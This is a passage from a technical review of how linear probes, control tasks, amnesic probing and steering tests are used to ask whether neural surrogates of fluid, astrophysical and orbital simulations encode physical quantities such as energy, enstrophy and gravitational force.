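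The comparison between JEPA and VideoMAE is the closest to a fair test of that claim, since both were trained on the same data for six passes. But the JEPA is a convolutional network and VideoMAE is a transformer, so some of the gap could come from the architecture rather than the training target.

The MPP row is harder to compare with the others. MPP was at a disadvantage because its pretraining had not included these three systems. Qu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the whole network instead of fitting a probe, which gave MPP the advantage of having every weight adjusted, so its errors don't indicate what its frozen representation contained. MPP also had a lower error than JEPA on convection, an exception to the general pattern that Qu and colleagues describe.

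DISCO's low errors are probably due in large part to its design. A large network reads the frames and generates the roughly 200,000 weights of a small network, which makes the forecast. If two runs differ in viscosity, information about the difference has to pass through this bottleneck for the forecasts to differ correctly. Qu and colleagues fitted their probe to the large network's output, a single list of 384 numbers. For shear flow on the full grid, the JEPA produces 128 numbers at each of 512 patches, and the probe has to find the relevant ones. DISCO was also pretrained on all of *The Well*, whereas each JEPA was trained on one system.

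The errors are hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the labels. If Qu and colleagues scaled each parameter to a variance of one, which is common practice, then always guessing the average would give an error of 1, and JEPA's error of 0.38 on shear flow would correspond to an $R^2$ of 0.62. That error is also an average over two parameters, so it could be 0.38 for both the Reynolds and Schmidt numbers, or 0.06 for one and 0.70 for the other. With the same scaling, JEPA's error of 0.13 on convection would correspond to an $R^2$ of 0.87, less than the 0.90 that a probe can reach by sorting the Rayleigh numbers into three groups.

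The result on labelling effort is similarly ambiguous. The full shear flow set has about 32,000 clips and the standard training split has 896 runs, so each run supplies about 36 clips with the same label. If Qu and colleagues drew their 10% sample clip by clip, it still contained nearly every run. The result would then show that JEPA needs fewer clips per run, but not that it needs fewer simulations.

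Qu and colleagues report no error bars and no probe results for an untrained network or the raw frames. Their results rank the models by how readable the parameters are, but they don't show how much of that readability comes from training.

### Internal energy in astrophysical flows

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes should be as simple as possible. Its method, PhyIP (Non-Invasive Physical Probe), fits one linear probe to a frozen network and uses the same probe weights at every time step. It then applies symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas, to find a short expression that reproduces the probe's output from physical variables such as pressure and density. If the search returns a known law, Internò and colleagues take this as evidence that the network encodes that law.

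They support the choice of a linear probe with a mathematical bound. Let $x_t$ be the state of the simulation and $s_t = \Phi(x_t)$ the quantity of interest. They assume that the network forecasts by adding a correction to the current state, $\hat{x}_{t+1} = x_t + g(h_t)$, where $h_t$ stands for the activations, and that zero activations mean no change, $g(0) = 0$. The best linear probe $W^*$ for the change $\Delta s_t = s_{t+1} - s_t$ then satisfies

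$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W^* h_t - \Delta s_t\|^2 \;\le\; C_1\,\epsilon \;+\; C_2\,K_\Phi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) \;+\; O(\Delta t^4)$$

The probe's error has three possible sources. The first is the network's forecasting error, $\epsilon$. The second is the curvature $K_\Phi$, which measures how much the state's effect on the quantity varies between states. The curvature is zero for a quantity proportional to pressure and positive for one that involves a squared velocity. The third shrinks quickly as the time step gets shorter.

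The derivation approximates the change in $s$ by its gradient times the change in the state. A network that forecasts well must encode the change in the state in its activations, and if the decoder $g$ is close to linear, a single matrix can extract it. Multiplying that matrix by the gradient gives a linear probe. The probe's weights are fixed, so it has to use the average gradient, and the curvature term accounts for the resulting mismatch.

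The bound is limited in two ways. First, the forecasting error constrains the full decoder $g$, but the derivation applies it to the decoder's linear approximation, and the decoder of a deep network need not be close to linear. Second, the bound concerns the change $\Delta s_t$, whereas PhyIP's probes predict the quantity itself, $s_{t+1}$. In a steady flow, nothing changes from one frame to the next, so a perfect forecaster of the assumed form can have zero activations for every steady flow, whatever its energy. A probe on those activations would correctly predict zero change but could not determine the energy.

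Internò and colleagues tested PhyIP on three datasets from *The Well*, which cover a layer where cold and hot gas mix and cool by radiation, the churning outer envelope of a red supergiant, and a supernova explosion. They trained four surrogates on each dataset and probed for the total internal energy at the next time step. The probe predicts the energy density at each point from the activations there, then sums over the domain.

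For the radiative layer, the best surrogate gave a correlation of 0.83 between predicted and true energy on the test runs, and the formula search returned $E \approx 1.48\,P$, close to the true relation $E = 1.5\,P$. For the red supergiant, the correlation was 0.91 and the formula was $E \approx 1.45\,P + 0.42\,\rho v_r^2$, where $\rho$ is density and $v_r$ is radial velocity. For the supernova, the correlations were about 0.2 or less and the formula had no physical meaning. The surrogates had also forecast the supernova poorly, and Internò and colleagues take this as confirmation that a linear probe succeeds when the network has learned the dynamics.

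Their other results fit that account less well. On the red supergiant, two surrogates based on Fourier transforms forecast better than the older of two convolutional designs, with errors of 0.05 and 0.04 against 0.09, but their probes had mean percentage errors of 95.1% and 92.5%, against 25.6% for the older design. The same pattern appears across datasets. One Fourier surrogate had a forecasting error of 0.49 on the radiative layer and a probe correlation of 0.61, while smaller forecasting errors on the supernova came with almost no correlation. These results don't contradict the bound, because the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ can differ between networks and systems, but they show that good forecasts were not a reliable sign that a probe could read the energy.

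Internò and colleagues interpret the second term in the supergiant formula as a correction for the kinetic energy of convection, because $\rho v_r^2$ has the units of energy density. The matching units are weak evidence for this, since their search already penalised formulas with inconsistent units. The target was also internal energy, which by definition excludes the kinetic energy of the gas's bulk motion. The term may instead describe an error in the probe that happens to correlate with fast upward and downward flows.

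It is also unclear whether the cooling rates in the test runs were new. Internò and colleagues describe the nine test runs of the radiative layer as covering nine unseen cooling rates. However, they say they followed the set-up of Ohana and colleagues, and they divided the dataset's 90 runs into 72, 9 and 9, the same proportions as that set-up's standard split. The standard split holds out no parameter values, so if they used it unchanged, the correlation of 0.83 applies to new initial conditions at cooling rates that were also in the training data.

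### A simpler baseline for the energy result

The surrogate for the radiative layer receives four fields: density, pressure and two components of velocity. The target is 1.5 times the pressure, added up over the domain. A probe of the same local form, applied to the input instead of the activations, would need only a weight of 1.5 on pressure and zero on everything else:

$$\hat{E} = \sum_{i,j}\left(0\cdot\rho_{ij} + 1.5\,P_{ij} + 0\cdot v_{x,ij} + 0\cdot v_{y,ij}\right)\Delta V$$

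This gives the energy of the current frame exactly, but the target is the energy one frame later, so the prediction would be off by whatever the gas gained or lost in between. PhyIP's probe had a mean error of 36.9%. The raw-input probe could be that inaccurate only if the energy typically changed by more than a third from one frame to the next. A steady loss of 37% per frame would leave less than 1% of the energy after ten of the run's 101 frames. The energy was therefore probably easier to read from the network's input than from its activations.

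Internò and colleagues do report a raw-input baseline, with a correlation of only 0.32, but it differs in form from PhyIP's probe. The baseline is a linear regression on the flattened fields, with a separate weight for every field at every grid point. At the listed resolution of 128 × 128, that means 65,536 weights, and the nine runs set aside for fitting probes have about 900 frames in total. The regression has to learn from those frames that every pressure value counts equally, whereas PhyIP's probe has this built in because it applies the same weights at every point. The gap between 0.32 and 0.83 therefore reflects the form of the probe as well as the contents of the network.

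Internò and colleagues don't report results for the local probe on raw input or for any probe on an untrained network. The local probe would be a strong competitor for the red supergiant too. Specific energy is not among that surrogate's inputs, and they argue that their probe has to derive it from pressure and density. However, in an ideal gas the energy per unit volume depends on pressure alone, and the formula they found depends mostly on pressure.

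The results still show that a linear probe could recover much of the pressure from the convolutional surrogates. This was not guaranteed, since the Fourier surrogates apparently scrambled the pressure too much for a linear probe to recover it for the supergiant. This is a modest finding about how information passes through a network, and it gives little reason to think that the network had learned a law relating energy to pressure.

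### What fine-tuning does to the evidence

Internò and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning can destroy the structure a researcher is trying to measure. The table gives the mean percentage error of three methods on the fluid datasets and on a test with planetary orbits, where the target is the gravitational force.

| System | PhyIP, frozen network | Linear regression on flattened raw input | Full fine-tuning |
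|---|---|---|---|
| Radiative layer | 36.9 | 58.5 | 41.2 |
| Red supergiant | 18.2 | 88.2 | 21.1 |
| Supernova | 140.4 | 142.1 | 18.3 |
| Planetary orbits | 24.5 | 65.2 | 81.5 |

The supernova row shows how fine-tuning can mislead a test of what a network has already learned. The surrogate forecast badly and its frozen activations gave almost no information about the energy, yet after fine-tuning it predicted the energy with an error of 18.3%. Anyone who saw only the second result might have concluded that the original network encoded the energy, when it learned to predict it from the labels used in fine-tuning.

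The fluid results give less evidence that fine-tuning destroys what a network has learned. On the radiative layer, full fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.81, against 0.83 for the frozen probe, and the errors on the red supergiant were also close. Fine-tuning did much worse than a frozen probe only in the orbit test. Internò and colleagues designed that test to respond to an earlier study that had used fine-tuning to argue that a network had failed to learn Newton's law of gravity.

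### Gravity in networks trained on orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Someone who knows only the ellipse can forecast where a planet will be, so a network's accurate forecasts don't show whether it represents anything like a force.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network predicted the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions of position had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

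To find out what lay behind the forecasts, they examined how the network generalises from a few examples, a tendency known as its inductive bias. They made 100 small datasets, each of which labels 100 inputs with a different linear function of the true Newtonian state: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset $D$ and recorded its predictions $\hat{m}_D$ on new inputs. For any two inputs, they could then calculate how similarly the copies treat them:

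$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) - \hat{m}_D(x_j)\big)^2\right]$$

The value is zero if every copy gives both inputs the same prediction, and more negative the more the predictions differ. Vafa and colleagues compared it with the value for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. A network that generalises from the Newtonian state should give similar predictions for the same pairs of inputs as the oracle does. Their network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

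They then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. With labels for 1% of the positions in our own solar system, the predicted forces were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression on five samples of the predictions. The correct law is $F \propto m_1 m_2/r^2$, but the five samples gave five different formulas. One of them, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, does not involve distance. Symbolic regression on the predictions of an oracle with access to the true state gave the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a collection of task-specific rules.

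They considered probing but decided against it. Many different descriptions of a system may be readable from the same activations, and a probe doesn't show which of them the network uses. The result can also depend on how the researcher writes down the system's state. Fine-tuning avoids both problems because it measures only behaviour on new tasks. It also matches how people use such networks in practice.

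Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment with a frozen network. A linear probe on the tenth block of the transformer predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 across 50 test sets, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. They think the network already encoded the force and fine-tuning overwrote it. Fine-tuning changed the weights in the deeper blocks by about 10%, and the activations there lost most of their similarity to the originals. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with speed and with distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass held steady. They attribute the overwriting to narrow training data. Every fine-tuning example had a star of the same mass, so the network could reduce its error with shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

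That explanation fits the solar-system test but not the formulas. Vafa and colleagues obtained their formulas after fine-tuning on thousands of systems whose stars varied tenfold in mass, and the formulas still did not match the law.

The comparison between 0.91 and 0.05 also involves differences other than the method. Internò and colleagues report fitting the frozen probe on 10,000 runs from the same varied distribution as the pretraining data, but they fine-tuned the network on the narrow set. Fitting a probe on the narrow set and fine-tuning on the varied one would separate the effect of the data from that of the method. They also list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, whereas Vafa and colleagues searched rates up to 0.0005 and found 0.0002 best for the force vectors. Larger steps are more likely to disturb what a network has learned. Finally, Internò and colleagues chose the tenth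 block by its performance on the 50 test sets, which makes 0.91 somewhat optimistic.

Their formulas give limited support to the claim that the network encodes Newton's law. The formula they select as best contains the term $0.1/r^2$, but it also contains a sine expression, and neither mass multiplies the inverse-square term. A simpler candidate from the same search, $F \approx 1/(1/r + 1.16)$, grows with distance, whereas gravity weakens.

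Both studies may be right about what they measured, because a force can be readable from a frozen network and still have little influence on what the network learns next. Internò and colleagues show that failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove the information was absent, but Vafa and colleagues show that whatever information the network contained did not help it generalise to forces from the labels it received.

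### Ellipses as an alternative to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, explain the failure differently. They examined the network Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had only a rough map of space. The network starts with an unrelated random vector for each of the 7,000 bins and has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. A linear probe on the trained vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a rough map can't calculate distances reliably, and so can't calculate a force. They acknowledge that the network might store positions nonlinearly, which its very accurate forecasts make plausible.

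They then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, which need no map, and varied how many past positions each network could use. They probed the networks for the force on the planet and for the parameters of its ellipse, such as the lengths of the axes. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ at the best layer.

| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
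| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

A network given 100 positions apparently fits an ellipse to the path so far and continues the curve, while one given only two represents the force much more precisely. The networks given more positions predicted more accurately, however, which counts against the idea that training a network to predict accurately leads it to learn the underlying law.

The correlation of 0.91 is about what one might expect from a network that had learned Kepler's ellipses and not Newton's force. Force was readable with an $R^2$ of 0.9 even in networks that seemed to be fitting ellipses, because a planet's place on its ellipse largely determines the force on it. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.83, though the two results are not strictly comparable because the networks and data differ.

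Even the score of 0.999 has a simple explanation. For a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, is approximately

$$a_t \approx \frac{r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

where $r_t$ is its position. The right-hand side is a linear combination of three positions. On a circular orbit of radius 1, with the step of 0.2 and the unit gravitational constant that Liu and colleagues use, it gives an acceleration of 0.997 where the true value is 1. A linear probe can therefore read the components of the force from any layer that holds the last two positions and an accurate forecast of the next one, even if the network never calculates a force as a separate step.

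Rearranged, the same equation shows what a network with two past positions has to do:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms are a fixed combination of the inputs, so only the force term requires nonlinear computation. Any network that forecasts accurately from two positions must therefore produce something very close to the force. Liu and colleagues limited the input to two positions, which guarantees this result, so their probe confirms a consequence of the task's design. With 100 positions, a network can solve the task in other ways, and the probe's score alone does not show which one it uses.

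## Whether a readable quantity survives controls and interventions

Researchers check a good probe score by running the same probe on controls, such as a network with random weights, and by changing the representation to see how the output responds. They developed both kinds of test on language models. *Readable Is Not Steerable*, a November 2026 preprint by Manvendra Modgil, applies versions of them to simulated fluids.

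### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language network. They also created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

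| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large MLP did nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe was almost as accurate on this network as on ELMo's second trained layer (96.3% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (20.6 against 31.4). The probe on the trained layer apparently relied less on recognising individual words, a difference that accuracy alone would have missed.

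*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has the same tag everywhere, so the best possible model only memorises. Control tasks are still standard advice, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for a probe.

Control tasks also work for simulations where the same settings recur in the training and test data. One example is giving each of the six Gray-Scott settings a random number, as suggested earlier. They don't help with enstrophy when every run starts from a new random field. A random label for one run doesn't help predict the label of another, so every probe would fail the control task, however flexible it was. Modgil therefore keeps the original labels and changes the network.

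### Removing a quantity from a representation

Amnesic probing tests whether a network needs a quantity by deleting it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, first train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech. If the probe reads along a direction $w$, they remove that direction from each representation $h$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

After researchers remove a probe's direction from the representation, the probe gets the same value, zero, for every input. They train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they pass the resulting representation to the rest of the network and measure how much worse the network performs.

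In tests on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing. Yet removing that information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe could also identify broad part-of-speech categories with 92.3% accuracy, but removing them cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample.

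Deleting anything from a representation can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues repeated each test, removing the same number of random directions instead. For part of speech, removing random directions left accuracy at 89.7%, so most of the damage came from the specific directions removed in the original test. For labels of grammatical dependency, they had to remove 738 directions, which reduced accuracy to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of that drop did not depend on which directions were removed.

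The method removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed a property from one layer of BERT, later layers sometimes recovered it. The method can also remove other properties that correlate with the target. In the Taylor-Green flow described earlier, enstrophy is always twice the energy, so removing one from a representation would also remove the other.

### Three properties of a representation

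Modgil intervenes on a representation by pushing it along a direction, then decodes the result as a flow. The flows are two-dimensional and decay without forcing. Modgil separates three properties that researchers often treat as one.

Two of these properties came up earlier. A quantity is decodable if a linear probe can read it, and steerable if moving the representation changes that quantity in the decoded output without breaking anything else.

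The third property is prominence. A quantity has it if it dominates the representation's main directions, so that a researcher could find it without labels. To measure this for enstrophy, Modgil uses runs without viscosity, in which enstrophy stays constant within a run but differs between runs. The method searches for directions $d$ along which the representation varies little within a run and a lot between runs, by making this ratio small:

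$$\frac{d^\top C_{\text{within}}\,d}{d^\top C_{\text{across}}\,d}$$

The two matrices contain the variances and covariances of the activations within and across runs. The search uses no physical labels. The prominence score is the largest absolute correlation between the log of a run's enstrophy and the run's position along any of the three best directions.

Modgil tested these properties in three pre-registered studies. For each study, Modgil fixed the hypotheses, pass marks and analysis code in a dated repository before opening the test data, and opened the data only once.

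### A JEPA against networks that never saw the physics

The first study tests whether learning to predict a flow organises a network's representation around fluid quantities. It compares six networks, one left untrained and the other five each trained from three random starting points, or seeds. All six use the same small convolutional encoder, which turns the velocity field of one frame into an 8 × 8 map with 128 numbers at each position. The probes read the average of each of these 128 numbers over the map. The shared design matters because small changes to it can make a quantity readable or unreadable. In pilot runs, adding layers that normalise each frame reduced the $R^2$ for energy to 0.02 or less.

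The table gives each network's training task and the $R^2$ for four quantities. Rotating area is the share of the fluid where rotation outweighs stretching. The viscosity probe receives the representations of two consecutive frames.

| Network | Training task | Log enstrophy | Vortex count | Rotating area | Log viscosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 0.727 | 0.531 | 0.456 | 0.481 |
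| JEPA | Predict the map of a later frame | 0.930 | 0.752 | 0.507 | 0.457 |
| Pooled JEPA | Predict only the 128 averages | 0.862 | 0.637 | 0.423 | 0.317 |
| Pixel predictor | Draw the velocity field of a later frame | 0.890 | 0.521 | 0.270 | 0.710 |
| JEPA on invented dynamics | Same as the JEPA, with data that follow no fluid equation | 0.956 | 0.789 | 0.504 | 0.522 |
| Static model | Represent shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of one frame alike | 0.973 | 0.842 | 0.673 | 0.699 |

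Modgil set three criteria for the JEPA. The structure criterion required it to improve on the untrained network for at least three of five quantities: enstrophy, palinstrophy, vortex count, rotating area and the rate of energy loss. An improvement counted if it raised $R^2$ by 0.20 or halved the unexplained variance. Rotating area had to be among the quantities that improved, so that the JEPA could not pass by representing the flow's overall strength better but not its geometry. The other two criteria required an $R^2$ of 0.6 for viscosity, at least 0.3 above the untrained network's, and a prominence score of 0.8 for enstrophy, at least 0.1 above the untrained network's.

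The JEPA failed all three tests. It improved enough on enstrophy, palinstrophy and vortex count, but its gain on rotating area was only 0.051. The gain on vortex count fell below the threshold when Modgil averaged each representation over small shifts of the input, so part of that gain came from the JEPA being less sensitive to where the vortices fall on the grid. For viscosity, the JEPA did slightly worse than the untrained network, and its prominence score for enstrophy was 0.356, against 0.514.

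The rise in enstrophy $R^2$ from 0.727 in the untrained network to 0.930 in the JEPA is weak evidence that the JEPA learned fluid dynamics, because two controls scored higher without training on fluid motion. A JEPA trained on invented dynamics reached 0.956. In these dynamics, each wave in the initial field fades and shifts at a random rate, without affecting the other waves. They conserve neither energy nor enstrophy, and nothing in them resembles one vortex carrying another along. The static model, which trained only on single frames and so had no information about motion, reached 0.973 and was the only network of the six to meet the structure criterion.

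A likely reason is that enstrophy can be calculated from a single frame, by taking differences between neighbouring velocities, squaring them and averaging over the grid. A convolutional network combines neighbouring values at every layer, and this encoder's last step is an average over the grid, so even with random weights it does part of this calculation. Training on almost any task with similar images could improve the filters.

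Modgil cautions that the invented flows change less from frame to frame than the real ones, which makes them easier to predict, and that the static model trains on shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of each frame, which the JEPA never receives. These copies may account for much of the static model's lead, so the comparison doesn't show that prediction is a worse training task. The confidence intervals also cover variation between trajectories but not between training runs, and each network had only three runs. The JEPA trailed the network trained on invented dynamics by 0.026 for enstrophy, with an interval from 0.020 to 0.034, and a few more runs could change a gap that small. Still, if real dynamics mattered as hypothesized, the JEPA should have had a clear advantage, and it had none.

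Viscosity should be a better test than enstrophy, because it concerns how the flow changes. Yet the static model's $R^2$ for viscosity was 0.699, well above the JEPA's 0.457. The energy relation given earlier, $dE/dt = -2\nu Z$, suggests how this can happen:

$$\nu \approx \frac{E(t) - E(t+\Delta t)}{2Z\,\Delta t}$$

The right-hand side contains only the energies of two frames and the enstrophy of one. A network that describes single frames precisely can therefore supply most of what a probe needs to estimate viscosity, and the probe compares the frames. A good viscosity probe on a pair of frames is not evidence that the network itself models change over time.

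Here the JEPA was better for vortex count and rotating area, and the pixel predictor was better for viscosity, at 0.710. The viscosity result complicates the conclusion of Qu and colleagues that predicting representations gives more physically informative networks than predicting pixels. The two studies use different flows, networks and probes, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the ranking evidently depends on which quantity the researcher chooses.

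### Drawing the flow makes enstrophy prominent

In Study 1, the pixel predictor had a prominence score of 0.821 for enstrophy, an unplanned result that looked like learned physics. Modgil followed this up on new data, including the runs with matched energy described earlier. On those runs, the pixel predictor scored 0.979 and an untrained network scored 0.177.

The network does not seem to have arrived at a conserved quantity because it was predicting the future. The score showed no trend as Modgil varied the forecast from 1 frame ahead to 32. Modgil then removed prediction altogether by training autoencoders, which compress a frame into a representation and redraw the same frame from it, and their scores were just as high.

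The second study tested this with newly trained networks on 1,005 unseen trajectories. It also tested the effect of VICReg, the loss that keeps a JEPA's representation from becoming constant. An untrained network had a prominence score of 0.38.

| Autoencoder draws | Prominence, plain | Prominence with VICReg | $R^2$, plain | $R^2$ with VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 0.860 | 0.522 | 0.862 | 0.933 |
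| Vorticity | 0.799 | 0.650 | 0.806 | 0.955 |

Both plain autoencoders passed the 0.70 mark for prominence. VICReg lowered prominence in both, but the drop for vorticity was 0.149, and Modgil had required at least 0.20 in each. The verdict was "partially supported". The networks from the exploratory stage would have passed on the same test data, with a drop of 0.262 for vorticity, so the result depended on which training runs Modgil used.

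VICReg made enstrophy easier to read with a probe but harder to find without one. Modgil suggests that VICReg keeps the information but spreads it across the representation. The search method may add to the effect because it reduces the 128 numbers to the 32 combinations that vary most before looking for slow directions. Information spread thinly over all 128 could be lost in that reduction.

However, VICReg also made the autoencoders' drawings about 25 times less accurate. This may explain some of the drop in prominence, because drawing the flow badly may not require storing the flow's strength as accurately. Modgil says this design cannot separate the two explanations. It would help to compare plain and VICReg autoencoders that have the same drawing error, which could be achieved, for instance, by stopping the plain ones early in training.

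For the vorticity autoencoder, the prominence of enstrophy has a simple explanation. Training minimises the mean squared error of the drawing, so the typical size of the drawn field is one of the most useful things to store. For vorticity, the mean squared size is the enstrophy, up to a factor of two. Modgil also trained autoencoders to draw the streamfunction $\psi$, a field whose contour lines follow the flow. Using $E(k)$ for the energy at wavenumber $k$, the mean squares of the three fields are

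$$\overline{\omega^2} = 2\sum_k k^2E(k), \qquad \overline{|u|^2} = 2\sum_k E(k), \qquad \overline{\psi^2} = 2\sum_k \frac{E(k)}{k^2}$$

A streamfunction drawing depends mostly on the largest eddies, which also contain most of the energy. As expected, the slow direction in the vorticity autoencoder followed enstrophy alone, while that of the streamfunction autoencoder leaned towards energy. The argument works less well for velocity. The mean square of velocity is the energy, yet the velocity autoencoder had the highest enstrophy score. Even there, learning to draw single frames was enough to make a conserved quantity prominent, without any training on how flows evolve.

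These results may also explain why enstrophy was not prominent in the JEPA in Study 1. When Modgil added VICReg to the pixel predictor, the predictor lost about two-thirds of its lead over a comparable JEPA. Modgil could not test the reverse by removing VICReg from the JEPA, because the JEPA doesn't train properly without it.

The enstrophy direction was prominent in the pixel predictor's representation, but moving the representation along it did not control the flow's enstrophy. In the exploratory stage, Modgil moved the representation two standard deviations either way along this direction. The enstrophy of the drawn flow changed by 1 to 5%, and its energy changed too. In two of three networks, the change in enstrophy was no larger than random directions could produce.

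### A readable direction that moves nothing

The third study looks for what Modgil calls dials, directions that do control the output. It describes each drawn flow by two numbers. Loudness is the log of the energy, $a = \log E$. Spectral shape is $s = \log(Z/E)$, which is higher when more of the energy is in fine eddies. Multiplying the whole velocity field by a constant changes $a$ but not $s$.

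Modgil began with 21 networks from the earlier work and tested the four main directions of each representation. None of the 84 directions changed the flow by as much as 0.1 log-units per standard deviation, or about 10% if the logs are natural. Modgil then fitted a direction to predict spectral shape. Its predictions correlated with the true shape at 0.97 to 0.99, but moving the representation along it barely changed the drawing. A direction in an untrained encoder predicted the shape almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96. This finding gave the preprint its title, but it comes from the exploratory stage, so Modgil did not test it under pre-registered rules.

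A network can contain a quantity in readable form and still not respond to changes along the readable direction. Suppose two components of a representation, $z_1$ and $z_2$, both equal the spectral shape for every real flow, but the decoder uses only $z_2$. A probe that reads $z_1$ is perfectly accurate, yet changing $z_1$ alone does not affect the output. Tests on real flows cannot detect this, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ always change together. Something like this probably happened in Modgil's networks. The networks drew flows with roughly the right spectral shape, so the decoder must have used information from outside the direction the probe had found.

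### Building a decoder with dials

Modgil's solution was to control how each quantity could reach the decoder. The new network has two encoders. One reads the original frame and produces eight numbers, called the dial code, which set a multiplier and an offset for each feature at every stage of the decoder. The other reads a copy of the frame rescaled to a standard strength and supplies the detailed content of the flow. The decoder still has to reproduce the flow at its true strength, and it can get that strength only from the dial code.

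Spectral shape needed a different approach, because rescaling a frame doesn't hide how fine its eddies are. Modgil randomly strengthened or weakened the fine eddies in the content encoder's input to make its spectral shape unreliable. Without this noise, a probe could read the true shape from the content input with an $R^2$ of 0.97, and Modgil found no shape dial. At the noise level chosen for the final test, the $R^2$ was 0.61 and a dial appeared. The content input still contained a fair amount of information about shape, so Modgil suggests that the decoder switches to the dial code once that code is the more reliable source.

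A user without labels would still have to find the right directions among the eight numbers. The obvious choice, the directions along which the data vary most, doesn't work here because loud flows in this dataset tend to have coarse eddies, so those directions mix the two quantities. For loudness, Modgil looked for the direction whose effect is closest to a pure rescaling. If $y_0$ is the original drawing, $y_\alpha$ the drawing after a push of size $\alpha$, and $c$ the best-fitting multiplier, the search minimises

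$$J = \frac{\sum \|y_\alpha - c\,y_0\|^2}{\sum \|y_\alpha - y_0\|^2}$$

The numerator is the part of the change that rescaling can't explain. Without the denominator, a direction with no effect would score best. For shape, Modgil first restricted the search to directions that leave the output's loudness unchanged for small pushes, then chose the one along which the data vary most.

To count as a dial, a direction had to pass these tests for pushes of up to two standard deviations either way:

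- The effect had to be at least 0.2 log-units per standard deviation and change steadily in one direction.
- When Modgil fed the altered drawing back into the encoder, the representation had to show a move close to the one commanded, and the change could not be mostly one fixed pattern stamped on every frame.
- The distribution of energy across eddy sizes had to stay realistic, and no more than 1% of frames could contain grid-like artefacts.
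- The direction had to affect the intended quantity and largely spare the other.

The last test uses the share of the change that goes into shape:

$$\sigma_{\text{shape}} = \frac{|\Delta s|}{|\Delta a| + |\Delta s|}$$

A push counts as a shape dial if it scores at least 0.7 and as a loudness dial if it scores at most 0.2. A push that raised $s$ by 0.4 and $a$ by 0.1 would score 0.8 and so count as a shape dial.

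Modgil added the limit on artefacts during development, after some strong dials turned 5 to 14% of frames into checkerboards at the largest pushes. The other tests did not detect this because they used the median frame. In the exploratory networks, a decoder that enlarged its feature maps differently removed the checkerboards.

### Three of five seeds

For the final test, Modgil trained five new networks and required at least four to have both dials on two unseen test sets, one of them with matched energy. All five had a loudness dial, but only three also had a shape dial, so the verdict was again "partially supported". Three successes out of five give a 95% interval of 15% to 95% for the true success rate. Even eight out of ten would give an interval of 44% to 97%.

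The two networks failed for different reasons. In one, the chosen direction had a weak, unsteady effect that mixed shape with loudness. In the other, the direction changed almost nothing but shape, and it failed only because the energy distribution went slightly outside the allowed range on the matched-energy set. Modgil's backup search rule also succeeded in three of the five networks, including the two that had failed. One rule or the other therefore found a usable direction for controlling shape in every network, which suggests that the search was less reliable than the network design. Modgil notes that this count gives each network two chances, and leaves the verdict unchanged.

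The controls support the explanation in terms of routes. Three networks trained without noise on the content input all had loudness dials but no shape dial, and three untrained networks had neither. A shape dial appeared only where Modgil had added noise to the content input, making that other source of shape information unreliable.

The dials worked because Modgil decided in advance which quantities to route through the dial code, so they are not evidence that a network trained in the usual way would have similar directions. They also made the drawings less accurate, with an error about 2.2 times that of the VICReg autoencoder. The tests used only drawings of single frames, so they don't show whether a surrogate uses enstrophy or spectral shape when it forecasts.

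### How far the findings extend

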